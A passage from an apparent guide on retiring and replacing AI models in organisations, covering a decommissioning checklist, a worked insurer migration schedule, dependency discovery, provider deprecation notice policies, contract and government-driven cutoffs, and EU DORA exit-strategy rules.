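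The standard requires continuity plans and phased roll-out but only recommends a rollback strategy, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's summary of requirements. An agency could therefore meet every requirement and still have no earlier version to return to when a new one fails.

Laws can also limit an owner's choices. The EU's AI Act uses "withdrawal" narrowly, to mean keeping a system that is in the supply chain from reaching the market. It uses "recall" for taking a system back from organisations that already have it, or disabling it for them. In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-21 requires federal agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet its minimum practices. GovLoop's *The Missing Conversation* understates this when it notes that M-25-21 and another memorandum, M-25-22, require agencies to keep inventories of their uses of AI but address end-of-life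 questions only implicitly. An agency that depends on a high-impact system needs a fallback before it checks for compliance, since a failed check could leave it with the insurer's problem and fewer options.

Neither the NIST provisions on decommissioning nor the Australian statements on impact, notice and shutdown require an owner to reopen decisions the system has already made. Johnson and colleagues found that owners rarely do so voluntarily.

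### Frimpong's protocol

Frimpong fills that gap with the AI Debris Decommissioning Protocol, a checklist of 13 steps, numbered 0 to 12. Each step should leave evidence that an auditor could inspect. The last column of the table applies the steps to the insurer.

| Step | What the owner does | What the insurer would have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Define what triggers withdrawal | Signed memo giving the reason and the threshold |
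| 1 | Freeze the record of decisions | Archive of claims, routing decisions and logs |
| 2 | Document the system's scope | Comparison of intended and actual uses |
| 3 | Review incidents and near misses | List of known errors and their causes |
| 4 | Audit the data | Check for wrong categories left in claim files |
| 5 | Look for leftover procedures | Comparison of procedures before and after the assistant |
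| 6 | Assess lost skills | Measure of how well staff sort claims by hand |
| 7 | Assess trust and fairness | Complaints, and any group of customers served worse |
| 8 | Provide redress | A way to challenge past decisions, with deadlines |
| 9 | Assign responsibility for what remains | Name of the responsible officer |
| 10 | Carry out repairs | Register of repairs and their progress |
| 11 | Explain what happened | Notices to customers and others affected |
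| 12 | Archive the lessons | Final review and revised purchasing terms |

Freezing the record early is sound. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, an early-stage proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise puts preserving evidence first, before a preferred explanation can become the official account. The insurer also has to hurry because it can archive its claims and the assistant's answers but not the weights, which the provider holds. If reviewers want to rerun a disputed claim to see what went wrong, they must do so before day 60.

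Other steps come too late for a planned withdrawal. Before choosing among its options, the insurer has to know how many claims its staff can sort, so the skills assessment in step 6 belongs at the start. Naming a responsible officer also belongs there, because someone has to run the plan. Frimpong's order makes more sense for an organisation that has already switched a system off in a hurry and is working out what it left behind. The paper does not report any withdrawal that followed the protocol, so the protocol's cost and its effect on what owners repair are unknown.

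Frimpong also raises a serious objection to the protocol. Organisations avoid assigning blame for a failed system because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Under the protocol, they would list their failures and name the person responsible, creating the evidence most likely to be used against them. An organisation that did this alone would also be at a disadvantage to less candid competitors.

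Frimpong responds that adoption should not depend on goodwill. Large buyers such as banks and health systems could require the protocol in their contracts, and regulators could make it a condition of a licence. An organisation that refused to document its failures would then lose business or its permission to operate. Frimpong adds that candid reporting needs legal protection, as in aviation, where reporting systems work because they shield those who report from some liability. If freezing the record, reviewing incidents and assigning responsibility do not get similar protection, Frimpong expects that mainly the organisations with the least to hide will adopt the protocol.

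The protection is probably the more important half of this answer, because a contract can force an insurer to file an incident review but can't easily force it to write an honest one. But if the protection also kept customers from using the review in court, people who had lost money through a misrouted claim would find that harder to prove. A narrower rule might spare the insurer a regulator's fine for a fault it disclosed promptly but still let customers claim compensation. Frimpong does not say which kinds of liability the protection should cover.

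### The insurer's 60 days

On the first day, the head of claims signs the decision to replace the model, takes charge of the plan and starts the archive. Staff begin sorting water-damage claims by hand. The rest of the work fits into 60 days as follows.

| Days | Work | Owner | What would stop the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Find everything that depends on the assistant | Head of IT operations | A dependent cannot use the new model's output, or nobody is responsible for it |
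| 11–25 | Test candidate models on past claims | Head of quality review | No candidate matches the old model, both overall and on urgent injury claims |
| 26–39 | Run both models on every claim, but act only on the old one's answers | Claims operations manager | The new model cannot keep up with 40,000 claims a day, or reviewers find a new kind of serious error |
| 40–46 | Move 5% of claims to the new model, then 25%, 50% and all | Claims operations manager | The error rate in the daily sample exceeds the old model's, or claims start to queue |
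| 47–60 | Spare time, with the old model still available | Head of claims | A serious fault appears after the full switch; claims return to the old model |

The quality reviewers are responsible for the testing because they do not run the assistant and have no reason to defend either model. Each stopping condition needs a numerical threshold before the stage begins. Otherwise, a manager who is behind schedule on day 38 will be tempted to decide that the errors are not serious.

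The schedule has 14 spare days, one too few to repeat the 15-day test, so the insurer should test at least two candidates from the start. If no candidate passes by day 39, there will not be enough time for both the parallel run and the staged switch before the model is retired.

The insurer should start preparing its fallback before then, on day 25, if testing has gone badly. Sorting every claim by hand would take a third more capacity than it has. It could hire and train temporary staff, or write simple rules that sort the easiest 10,000 claims by type of policy, but either would take weeks. Preparing a fallback that proves unnecessary would waste some money, but without one the queue would start growing on the day the model went offline.

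A second schedule has to cover the claims the old assistant has already misrouted. If the fault began 100 days before the reviewers noticed it, about 20,000 claims went to the wrong team. Some will have since reached the right team, but others may have ended in a refusal or a lower payment. Replacing the model will not correct those claims, so the head of claims should name someone to find them and give that person a deadline too.

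The spare days belong at the end so that the insurer can use the new model for all its claims while the old one is still available as a fallback. Each day of delay in an earlier stage shortens that period by a day. If the switch finishes on day 60, the insurer will have met its deadline, but the first serious fault in the new model will leave it with only its manual process.

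## Finding everything that depends on the system

The insurer's plan gives the head of IT operations ten days to find everything that depends on the claims assistant. The program that sends claims to the model is easy to find. But suppose the fraud team keeps a spreadsheet that reads the assistant's routing log every night and counts injury claims by postcode. The fraud team never asked permission, and IT has no record of the spreadsheet. If the new model writes "bodily injury" where the old one wrote "injury", the count will drop to zero, and the fraud team may not notice for weeks.

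### Why owners do not know their dependents

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, applies the term "undeclared consumer" to a system that uses a model's output without declaring that it does. Such consumers appear when anyone can read the output, either live or in files and logs, because engineers working to a deadline take whatever data is most convenient. The owner then can't safely change the model, even to improve it. For example, if a model always overestimates repair costs and another program subtracts a little to compensate, correcting the model makes the other program's estimates too low.

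These links are harder to trace than links within code. A compiler can list which parts of a program use which other parts, but Sculley and colleagues found far fewer tools that do this for data. They write from experience and give no measurements, so we can't tell from the paper how common undeclared consumers are.

Hosted language models have added two more ways to lose track of what depends on a system. Staff can build a working assistant in a provider's web dashboard without leaving any trace in the company's code. Companies also buy software that calls a model, and they may not know which one. In *Assistants API beta deprecation*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer described clients who built assistants in OpenAI's dashboard and used them through the developer's app. The clients didn't read OpenAI's documentation, and the developer saw no warning on the dashboard's list of assistants.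 Another participant pointed out that a "Learn more" link appeared when someone created or edited an assistant.

### What can depend on a model

The table gives an invented example of each kind of dependent at the insurer.

| Dependent | Example at the insurer | What happens when the model is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Direct caller | Program that sends each claim to the model | It gets error messages |
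| Vendor or plug-in | Chat window on the website, bought from a supplier | It stops, or the supplier changes the model |
| Reader of outputs | Fraud team's spreadsheet | It gets no data, or data in a new form |
| Fine-tuned model | Version trained on past water-damage claims | It usually stops too |
| Stored material | Instructions and conversations on the provider's servers | If the storage service closes too, nobody can read them |
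| Test or filter | Monthly check in which the model grades letters to customers | New grades are not comparable with old ones |
| Published research | Study of how accurately the model sorts claims | Nobody can rerun it |

### How to search, and what each method misses

The quickest way to start is to export the company's usage by model and by API key, the password that a program sends with each request. The export identifies each program that calls the old model if every program has its own key, but it shows only the combined usage of programs that share one. A job that runs once a quarter has about a one in three chance of appearing in a 30-day export, so the insurer should ask for a full year. The export will still omit vendors, which use their own accounts, and the fraud team's spreadsheet, which never calls the model.

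Searching the company's code for the model's name, its aliases and the provider's web addresses can find programs that have not run recently, but it misses a model name that someone typed into a dashboard or stored in a database. Mittal (2026), in *How to find which Azure OpenAI Assistants APIs in my subscription*, asked on Microsoft's support forum how to find uses of one feature on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Jerald Felix, a volunteer moderator, replied that no single tool would find every use. He suggested listing all the company's OpenAI resources on Azure, retrieving the assistants stored in each, searching code and set-up files for phrases that indicate the feature's use, and checking traffic logs for recent calls. The logs help only if someone had already switched on logging.

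Once the insurer knows which models it uses, a program can check them for retirement dates every day. OpenAI includes an optional shutdown date in the model list that its API returns. That field covers only models, so a customer would not learn from it that OpenAI was closing a feature.

The insurer should ask each vendor whether specific features depend on the system being retired. In *Clarification regarding "Custom Assistant" and OpenAI Deprecation (August 2026)*, a customer posting as eranmre2 asked the maker of a chatbot called AnyChat whether one named feature relied on the API that OpenAI was about to close. A question that specific is better than asking whether the product will be "affected", because the vendor has to check before answering. The insurer should also ask who stores the conversations. OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) told customers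 that the company would switch off its integration a day before OpenAI's shutdown and would not support the replacement. Customers would lose access to their chat history through OpenWidget, so anyone who wanted a copy had to export it from OpenAI first. A vendor's answer can still be wrong if the vendor relies on another supplier and hasn't checked with them.

A short announced outage, sometimes called a brownout, can expose forgotten programs that still call a system. GitHub (2026) scheduled two brownouts, on 16 and 23 July 2026, for GitHub Models, a service that gave programmers access to many models, before retiring it on 30 July. During each one, requests would temporarily return errors. All three dates were Thursdays, so a job that ran only on Mondays would first have failed on 3 August, after the service had been retired. A brownout also misses programs that keep retrying until the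 service returns, and programs that skip failed requests without alerting anyone.

The insurer can use the same idea without delaying claims by leaving the assistant running and blocking access to the routing log for all but approved programs. The block should last at least a full day because the fraud team's spreadsheet runs at night. The insurer could then keep the block in place and grant access on request, which is close to what Sculley and colleagues recommend for preventing undeclared consumers.

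The vendor questions should go out on day 1 because the replies will probably take longest. The brownout should come after the other methods have found the important dependents, but early enough to leave time to repair whatever it breaks.

### What broke when the Assistants API ended

OpenAI's Assistants API let developers store an assistant's configuration on OpenAI's servers, including its instructions, model and the tools it could use. The API also stored each conversation there as a "thread". OpenAI shut the API down on 26 August 2026, after a year's notice.

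In *Recovering an Assistant's instructions after the Assistants API shutdown* (2026), a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a developer wrote the day after the shutdown that it had taken down the company's help bot. A former colleague had created the assistant by hand in the dashboard years earlier, so the company had no copy of the instructions. The documents that the bot searched were still there, but every attempt to read the assistant itself returned "not found". OpenAI's documentation assistant wrongly told the developer that the old request would still work, which wasted more time.

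Others in the discussion had similar trouble. One had known about the retirement but "didn't know we were using it", and recovered the instructions from logs that their company happened to have sent to a monitoring service. Another complained that OpenAI's emails announced the end of the API without stating that customers' content would be deleted too. A participant whose users had complained within hours wanted OpenAI to block the API a week before deleting anything. That would have worked as a brownout, and anyone who discovered the problem could still have recovered their instructions.

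Stored conversations also became unreadable. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that the request to retrieve a thread's messages no longer works and tells customers to use messages stored by their own application. Customers who kept no copies have therefore lost access to their conversations, even if OpenAI still holds the data. These reports can't show how many customers were affected, because people who migrated in time had little reason to post.

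Customers who followed the guide could face a second move. The guide recommended turning each assistant into a reusable "prompt", also stored by OpenAI, but in June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire these prompts on 30 November. In *Deprecation notice*, a forum thread, a developer asked how clients could trust work that would be deleted less than a year after it was written. OpenAI set the same end date for its Evals platform, where customers kept tests of their models. A customer could lose an assistant, its replacement and the tests for comparing them in just over three months. Instructions and tests kept with the customer's own code would have survived all three shutdowns.

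### Fine-tuned models that customers cannot rebuild

OpenAI's *Deprecations* set 23 October 2026 as the end date for many older models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, o1 and o4-mini, and several fine-tuned versions. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted 17 model names, six of them fine-tuned. It also pointed out that a search of OpenAI's page for "fine-tun" would turn up a sentence saying that fine-tuned models were not affected. That sentence belonged to two announcements from 2023, but a hurried reader could easily have assumed it applied to the 2026 shutdown.

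OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. From 2 July 2026 it refused new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. A company that ran its model only for a quarterly report could have lost the ability to rebuild it and not noticed.

Active customers have until 6 January 2027 to train a successor. A customer in another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, wrote that the platform offered ordinary fine-tuning only on versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement fine-tuning only on o4-mini. The o4-mini option ended in October, and OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their fine-tuned versions on 14 January 2027. If the customer's list was complete, a model retrained on the last permitted day would work for about eight days.

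Owners of these models therefore have to try a newer model with a better prompt, or fine-tune again somewhere else. Microsoft may give them more time. Its June 2026 schedule kept fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running on Azure until October 2027, a year longer than the base model, though Microsoft has since changed several other dates. Fine-tuning elsewhere requires the original training examples, so an inventory should record where they are and whether anyone still has permission to use them.

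### When the schedule lists no replacement

Microsoft Foundry gives Azure customers access to models from many developers. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* counts 29 models on Foundry's schedule that stop working between 7 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. Fifteen were generally available, rather than in preview or already deprecated. Microsoft listed a replacement for only nine of the 29.

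At least one of the 20 models does have a successor. OpenAI's schedule recommends replacing the March 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, a speech-to-text model, with the December 2025 version. But OpenAI will shut down the December version on 26 February 2027, five weeks after the March version. An inventory therefore needs the retirement date of each proposed replacement as well as its name.

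Retirement dates also need regular checking because they can move earlier or later. Between June and December 2026, Microsoft postponed the retirement of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o from October to January, and brought forward the retirement of gpt-realtime-2, a voice model, from May 2027 to January. A team still using the June schedule would expect the voice model to remain available over three months longer than it will.

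### Safety tools as dependencies

An inventory can easily omit a safety tool, because people tend to think of it as protecting the product rather than as part of it. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1, and websites use it to hold back abusive comments. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration.

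*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers including the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. This information dates from 2021 or earlier, so it doesn't show who still relies on the service. Smaller users are even harder to count. *Discourse Google Perspective API* describes a plug-in that checks posts for toxicity on forums that run the Discourse software. A volunteer moderator who installed the plug-in years ago may never have dealt with Jigsaw directly.

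What happens on 1 January depends on how each website's software handles a missing score. If the software holds every comment until a score arrives, users will complain within hours. If it treats an error as a pass, abusive comments will appear and the system will seem to be working normally. Owners can find out beforehand how their site will respond by cutting off the scoring service on a test copy.

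AI development also depends on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 223 papers that used it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training text. A model's published safety score can therefore depend on Perspective even if the finished product never calls it.

Those scores were unstable before the shutdown. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without giving users fixed versions. When researchers rescored a standard set of test prompts with a later version, the number it labelled toxic fell by 49%. The retraining also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. Comparing an old Perspective score with a new one from a different tool would be even less reliable.

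Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that other tools could still be compared with it. A website could save Perspective's scores for a sample of its own comments before the end of the year, then check where a new tool's scores differ. It should not tune the new tool to match every old score, because the tool would then repeat Perspective's mistakes. An early version of Perspective, for example, rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

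### Research that nobody can rerun

Researchers may need a model again years after their last request. In March 2023, OpenAI withdrew Codex, an early model for writing code that many papers had used. After researchers objected, it let them apply for continued access. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites a later case in which Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study because OpenAI had withdrawn the model text-davinci-003. Readers could inspect the data and code but could not repeat the step that produced the data. Four of the eight model variants used in the 2026 paper also became unavailable a month after the measurements.

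In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that 20,575 used a closed model (one whose weights are not public) from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of those papers, 71.6% used at least one model that its provider had deprecated by June 2026, and 34.3% used at least one that no longer ran by then.

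The second figure overstates the loss, because it includes papers that compared several models, only one of which is no longer available. For 1,348 papers, or about 7%, every closed model from the three companies was no longer available. That number must have risen in October, when OpenAI shut down GPT-4, the closed model that appeared most often in the sample. Only 14% of mentions gave an exact snapshot, so for most of the others a reader can't be sure which version produced the result.

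Medicine has a similar problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. For 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by publication or was due to do so within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had retired it. The 42% is now too low, because the researchers counted about 1,300 mentions of GPT-4o as having no retirement date, and OpenAI has since announced one.

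When a model is retired and researchers can no longer rerun an experiment that used it, the published result may still be true, but a hospital that relied on the paper can't check whether the model would have done equally well on the hospital's own patients. Dong and colleagues propose that authors report the exact model version, how they accessed it, its status and a plan for replication after retirement.

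Wolfrath and colleagues extracted model names with a GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI will retire from its own service in January 2027. Dong and colleagues used Gemma 4, whose weights are public, so anyone who keeps a copy can rerun the extraction.

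## Giving notice, and preparing for access that ends suddenly

Once operators have found everything that depends on a model, they still have to move it all off the model before access ends. The provider's notice policy usually determines how much time they have, but a contract dispute, a government order or a bankruptcy can leave much less.

### What providers promise

The four largest sellers of access to models make different kinds of promise.

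| Provider | Notice promised | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | None, but Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service set their own dates |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants and image models, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Retirement date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before, or 30 for previews | Security or compliance problems |
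| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | No minimum period given |

Microsoft gives the earliest warning because customers can look up a model's retirement date on the day it launches. Planning for the replacement is harder because Microsoft names it only 90 to 120 days before retirement, on the grounds that an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers moved.

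Microsoft's two meanings for "Deprecated" can also mislead customers who check these dates automatically. In its documentation, the word describes a model that still works for existing customers, but in the data its API returns, it means that the model has been retired. A program that sends an alert only when the API returns "Deprecated" would send it after the model had stopped working.

Anthropic's promise only covers retirement, so it did not help customers in June 2026, when the company suspended Fable 5 on the day the export controls took effect.

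One model can have several retirement dates. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on its own service on 14 January 2027. A June 2026 schedule from Microsoft listed the model's retirement from Azure as 14 October 2026, while Microsoft's schedule for its US government cloud listed 14 October 2027. The date can also depend on how a customer buys capacity. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked whether the removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February also applied to Azure. According to the accepted answer, Azure's Standard deployments would lose the model on 31 March and other deployment types would lose it on 1 October.

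A cloud company may also drop a model before its maker does. Alex (2026) asked Microsoft to keep the video model Sora 2 on Azure until 24 September, the date OpenAI had set for retiring it from its own service. Microsoft's policy is not to extend retirement dates at a customer's request, although it has moved several on its own initiative.

### How well they keep to it

Anthropic has kept its promise on notice, but recently it has given little more than the minimum. Its deprecation history shows about six months' notice for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. The company also publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model, generally a year after release. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that date passed on 15 October 2026, so its users could get a 60-day notice at any time.

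OpenAI's record is mixed. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 and o3. But the page on which it promises at least six months for generally available models also shows that it gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions only 92 days, from notice on 14 October 2026 to shutdown on 14 January 2027. None of the four has "preview" in its name, and none is a chat, coding or research variant, which OpenAI lists as examples of specialised models. The page gives no reason for the shorter period, and mentions no safety or compliance concern.

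In the title of a thread on OpenAI's forum, dated 30 October, a developer complains that the shutdown comes "without required notice". In another thread, a developer asks the company to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement behaves the same way. OpenAI had said that an earlier round of shutdowns in 2026 was meant to improve reliability and simplify the choice of models, according to an email quoted in *Deprecation notice*. If those ordinary business reasons also explain the January shutdown, OpenAI has broken its own policy.

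OpenAI treated GPT-4.1's users fairly well in one respect, by giving them a stable model for a long time. In April 2025, the month it released the model, its employee Ted Sanders wrote that the company did not want to force developers to "swap models every few months" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months. However, its users had a short period in which to move to another model.

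Short notice is also hard to predict. A developer in *Deprecation notice* guessed that the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex would be the next one OpenAI retired at short notice, but OpenAI gave six months' notice, twice the minimum for that type of model.

Google's notices are the shortest. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash as a generally available model on 13 August 2026, at an introductory price set to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, 56 days later, Google announced that it had deprecated the model and was already sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes contain no earlier warning.

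On 18 September Google told users of its Gemini 2.5 models that these were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash 45 days later, on 2 November, with effect from 1 December. On 1 December Google gave 14 days' notice for Gemini 4 Argon, which it had released on 13 October as its most capable model.

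In each of these cases Google reroutes requests to a newer model instead of returning an error. This spares customers an outage but removes the clearest sign that anything has changed. An online shop that missed the announcement would be running its assistant on a model it had not tested, and paying the new model's price. Rerouted requests can still fail. Google warned that the models replacing Gemini 2.5 no longer accept some settings. The model replacing Argon accepts the same requests but can take longer on hard tasks, so Google advised customers to check how long their programs wait for an answer.

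Azure also moves Standard deployments to a replacement model when it retires the old one, unless the customer opts out. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o from Standard deployments in March 2026, it moved customers to GPT-5.1, which had not been available as a Standard deployment until then. Customers who opt out keep control of the change, but their deployment stops working when the model is retired.

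### Notices that are late, wrong or unusable

A notice helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and different channels sometimes give different information. According to a thread on OpenAI's forum, an email announced the end of several text-to-speech models while the deprecations page did not mention it. The page now lists them. One of those models, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o mini TTS, had a shutdown date of 23 July in the earlier 2026 round, but the date is now 6 January 2027. Anthropic advises customers who use Claude through a cloud platform to check the dates themselves rather than rely on an email.

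Some customers get notice but no replacement they can use. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a developer of a family wellness app wrote that its Canadian users' data had to be processed in Canada. Google had announced that Gemini 2.5 Flash would move to a limited form of access in October 2026, though its email and documentation gave dates four days apart. The recommended replacements ran only in the United States, the European Union or an unspecified location. Google added a suitable model in Canada, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 9 November, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. This was about three weeks after the later of the two dates.

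Access can also close early for anyone who counts as a new customer. c-endo reported in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that Google refused requests for a model before its published shutdown date. Google Cloud blocks new access a month before retirement. Azure does so 12 months after launch, typically six months before retirement, and applies the cutoff to each subscription separately. If a company opened a subscription for a new department after that cutoff, the department could not use a model the rest of the company still had.

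### How much notice a dependent needs

The insurer's plan for replacing its claims assistant used 46 of its 60 days, but it assumed that nothing would go wrong. The *Gemini migration guide* includes a stage for revising the prompts or fine-tuning the new model if it does worse than the old one, and the insurer set aside no time for this.

The table adds some likely setbacks, one after another, with invented but plausible durations.

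| What happens | Extra days | Total | With 60 days | With 92 days | With 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 0 | 46 | 14 to spare | 46 to spare | 137 to spare |
| The notice sits unread for two weeks | 14 | 60 | None to spare | 32 to spare | 123 to spare |
| No model passes; staff revise prompts for 5 days and repeat the test | 20 | 80 | 20 short | 12 to spare | 103 to spare |
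| The model that passes needs a new supplier, with a contract and security review | 45 | 125 | 65 short | 33 short | 58 to spare |

Sixty days is enough for an insurer that has at most one small setback. The difference between 92 days and six months matters mainly to organisations that may have to change supplier, which are often the larger and more closely regulated ones.

The insurer can do most of this work before it receives notice. It can keep its inventory current, send providers' emails to a mailbox that several people read, sign a contract with a second supplier, and test the newest candidates every quarter. Only the parallel run and the staged switch then remain, which take 21 days.

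That is still longer than the 14 days Google gave users of Gemini 4 Argon. An organisation that needs three weeks to change models safely should not build an important process on a model the provider can withdraw with two weeks' notice, unless it has a fallback to use in the meantime.

For Azure customers who reserve capacity in a particular region, Microsoft makes the replacement model available for testing there only about 30 days before the old one retires. The insurer needs 36 days to test the replacement, run both models in parallel and switch. It could start testing earlier on Azure's global service, where the replacement appears about 90 days before retirement, but a company whose data must stay in one region could test there only with invented or anonymised claims.

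### When the provider ends the contract

OpenAI's decision to stop supplying the programming tool Cursor shows how little a retirement policy protects a customer whose contract ends. SpaceX had bought Cursor, and OpenAI's custom agreement with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited period after a change of control. OpenAI cancelled in August 2026 with 76 days' notice, until 12 November, which it described as the maximum under the contract. OpenAI's six-month minimum notice period did not apply because it covers only the retirement of a model.

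OpenAI's reasons concerned Elon Musk's other companies, not anything Cursor or its users had done. OpenAI wrote that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken its contract after Musk's takeover, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, also now part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. It added that it needed to be sure customers would use its next model, Astra, within those terms.

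OpenAI may well have had good grounds for its distrust, but it also competes directly with Cursor, the company it was cutting off. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor had been selling Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI division, since July. A customer cannot easily tell a supplier's safety concern from its commercial interest, but the difference hardly matters for planning because either can end the service.

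Cursor's users also had less time than the 76 days suggest. OpenAI said it would not provide future models to Cursor, so anyone who needed the newest one had to look elsewhere as soon as it came out. The others could stay with Cursor and change models, or keep OpenAI's models and change tools. A team that had tuned its instructions to an OpenAI model would probably find it easier to change tools, while a team that had built its working habits around Cursor might prefer to change models.

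These developers had no contract with OpenAI and no say in the sale. OpenAI acknowledged that they were the most affected and offered to support them. Anyone who buys a product built on another company's model is in the same position, so the insurer should ask its vendors what happens if they or their model provider are sold.

### When a government bars a supplier

A decision by the US government forced its own Department of Defense to plan for losing a model. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified military networks, partly through software from the contractor Palantir. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

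On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the defence department six months to phase them out. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Under the designation, contractors also have to keep Claude out of their work for the department.

The insurer would need less than six months, even after all the setbacks in the table. But it can send a claim to a new model as soon as it has a contract, whereas a military office has to wait until someone approves the new model for a classified network, and then test whatever Palantir or another contractor had built around the old one. The order also reached many contractors at once, including some that may not have known which of their tools used Claude.

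Anthropic challenged the designation under two laws. In August a federal court in California found one version to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A contractor that waited for the courts to settle the matter would have used up the six months without getting an answer.

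The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. A government could make the same argument about any hosted model, whether or not it is sound in Anthropic's case.

### When the vendor fails

A failing company may be unable to give proper notice even if it wants to. Humane sold a wearable assistant called the AI Pin for $699. On 18 February 2025 it announced that it was selling most of its assets to HP and that Pins would stop connecting to its servers ten days later. Without the servers, the Pins could not answer questions or make calls. Humane told owners to download their data before it was deleted, and limited refunds to people who had bought a Pin within about the previous 90 days.

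HP bought the technology but did not take on the obligation to keep the Pins working. Business customers face the same risk when they buy from a young AI company, because an acquirer may want its engineers or patents but not its product. Even a financially healthy company can end a service quickly. GitHub gave existing customers of GitHub Models 29 days' notice.

### Protections and their limits

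No single protection covers all of these events.

| Protection | Scheduled retirement | Provider ends contract | Government order | Vendor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit clause | Helps if it sets a longer notice period | Helps | No | Little, if nobody is left to provide the service |
| Tested second provider | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the order covers both | Yes |
| Escrow | Rarely | Depends on the release terms | No | Yes, if someone can run what is released |
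| Open-weight model on own hardware | Yes | Yes | Depends on the order | Yes |
| Dedicated capacity | Sometimes | No | No | No |

An **exit clause** sets out what the provider must do when the contract ends. The insurer would want a minimum period of continued service, a right to export its stored instructions and conversations, and the same minimum period if either company is sold. The last provision needs attention because Cursor's custom agreement with OpenAI was what allowed OpenAI to leave. Small customers generally have to accept the provider's standard terms.

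A **second provider** is the most broadly useful protection, but only if the insurer keeps using it. If the account sits unused, the provider may treat the insurer as a new customer on the day it needs access, and prompts written for one model may work badly on another. The insurer could continuously send 2% of its claims, or 800 a day, through the second provider. That would keep the account active and let the insurer compare the two models' error rates daily. The two providers should not run on the same cloud platform, because one outage or dispute could then cut off both.

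Under an **escrow** agreement, an independent company holds a copy of a vendor's software and releases it to the customer if the vendor fails. This works well for an insurer whose claims software was built by a small vendor. It does not help much if that software sends every claim to a hosted model, because the vendor has no weights to deposit. To run the released code, the insurer would still need a model, an account with its provider and someone who understood the code.

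An **open-weight model**, whose weights anyone can download, keeps working after its maker withdraws it or goes out of business. The insurer would have to pay for hardware and for staff who can run and secure the model. It could reduce the cost by using a small model only for the simplest claims and leaving the rest to its staff.

Paying for dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date would help a company that needed a few more weeks to finish its tests. It would not have helped Cursor, because this option depends on the goodwill of the provider that is withdrawing access.

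### What DORA requires

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the provider's failure, a decline in the quality of its service and the end of the contract. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory obligations or harming the service its clients receive. It must also identify alternatives, write down its plan for moving to them, test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically.

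Article 30 also requires contracts for such services to include a transition period during which the provider continues the service. An AI company that offers only standard terms with no such period would therefore be unsuitable for this work. But the duty falls on the financial firm, and a clause cannot keep a bankrupt provider running or override an export order, so the exit plan also has to work without the transition period.

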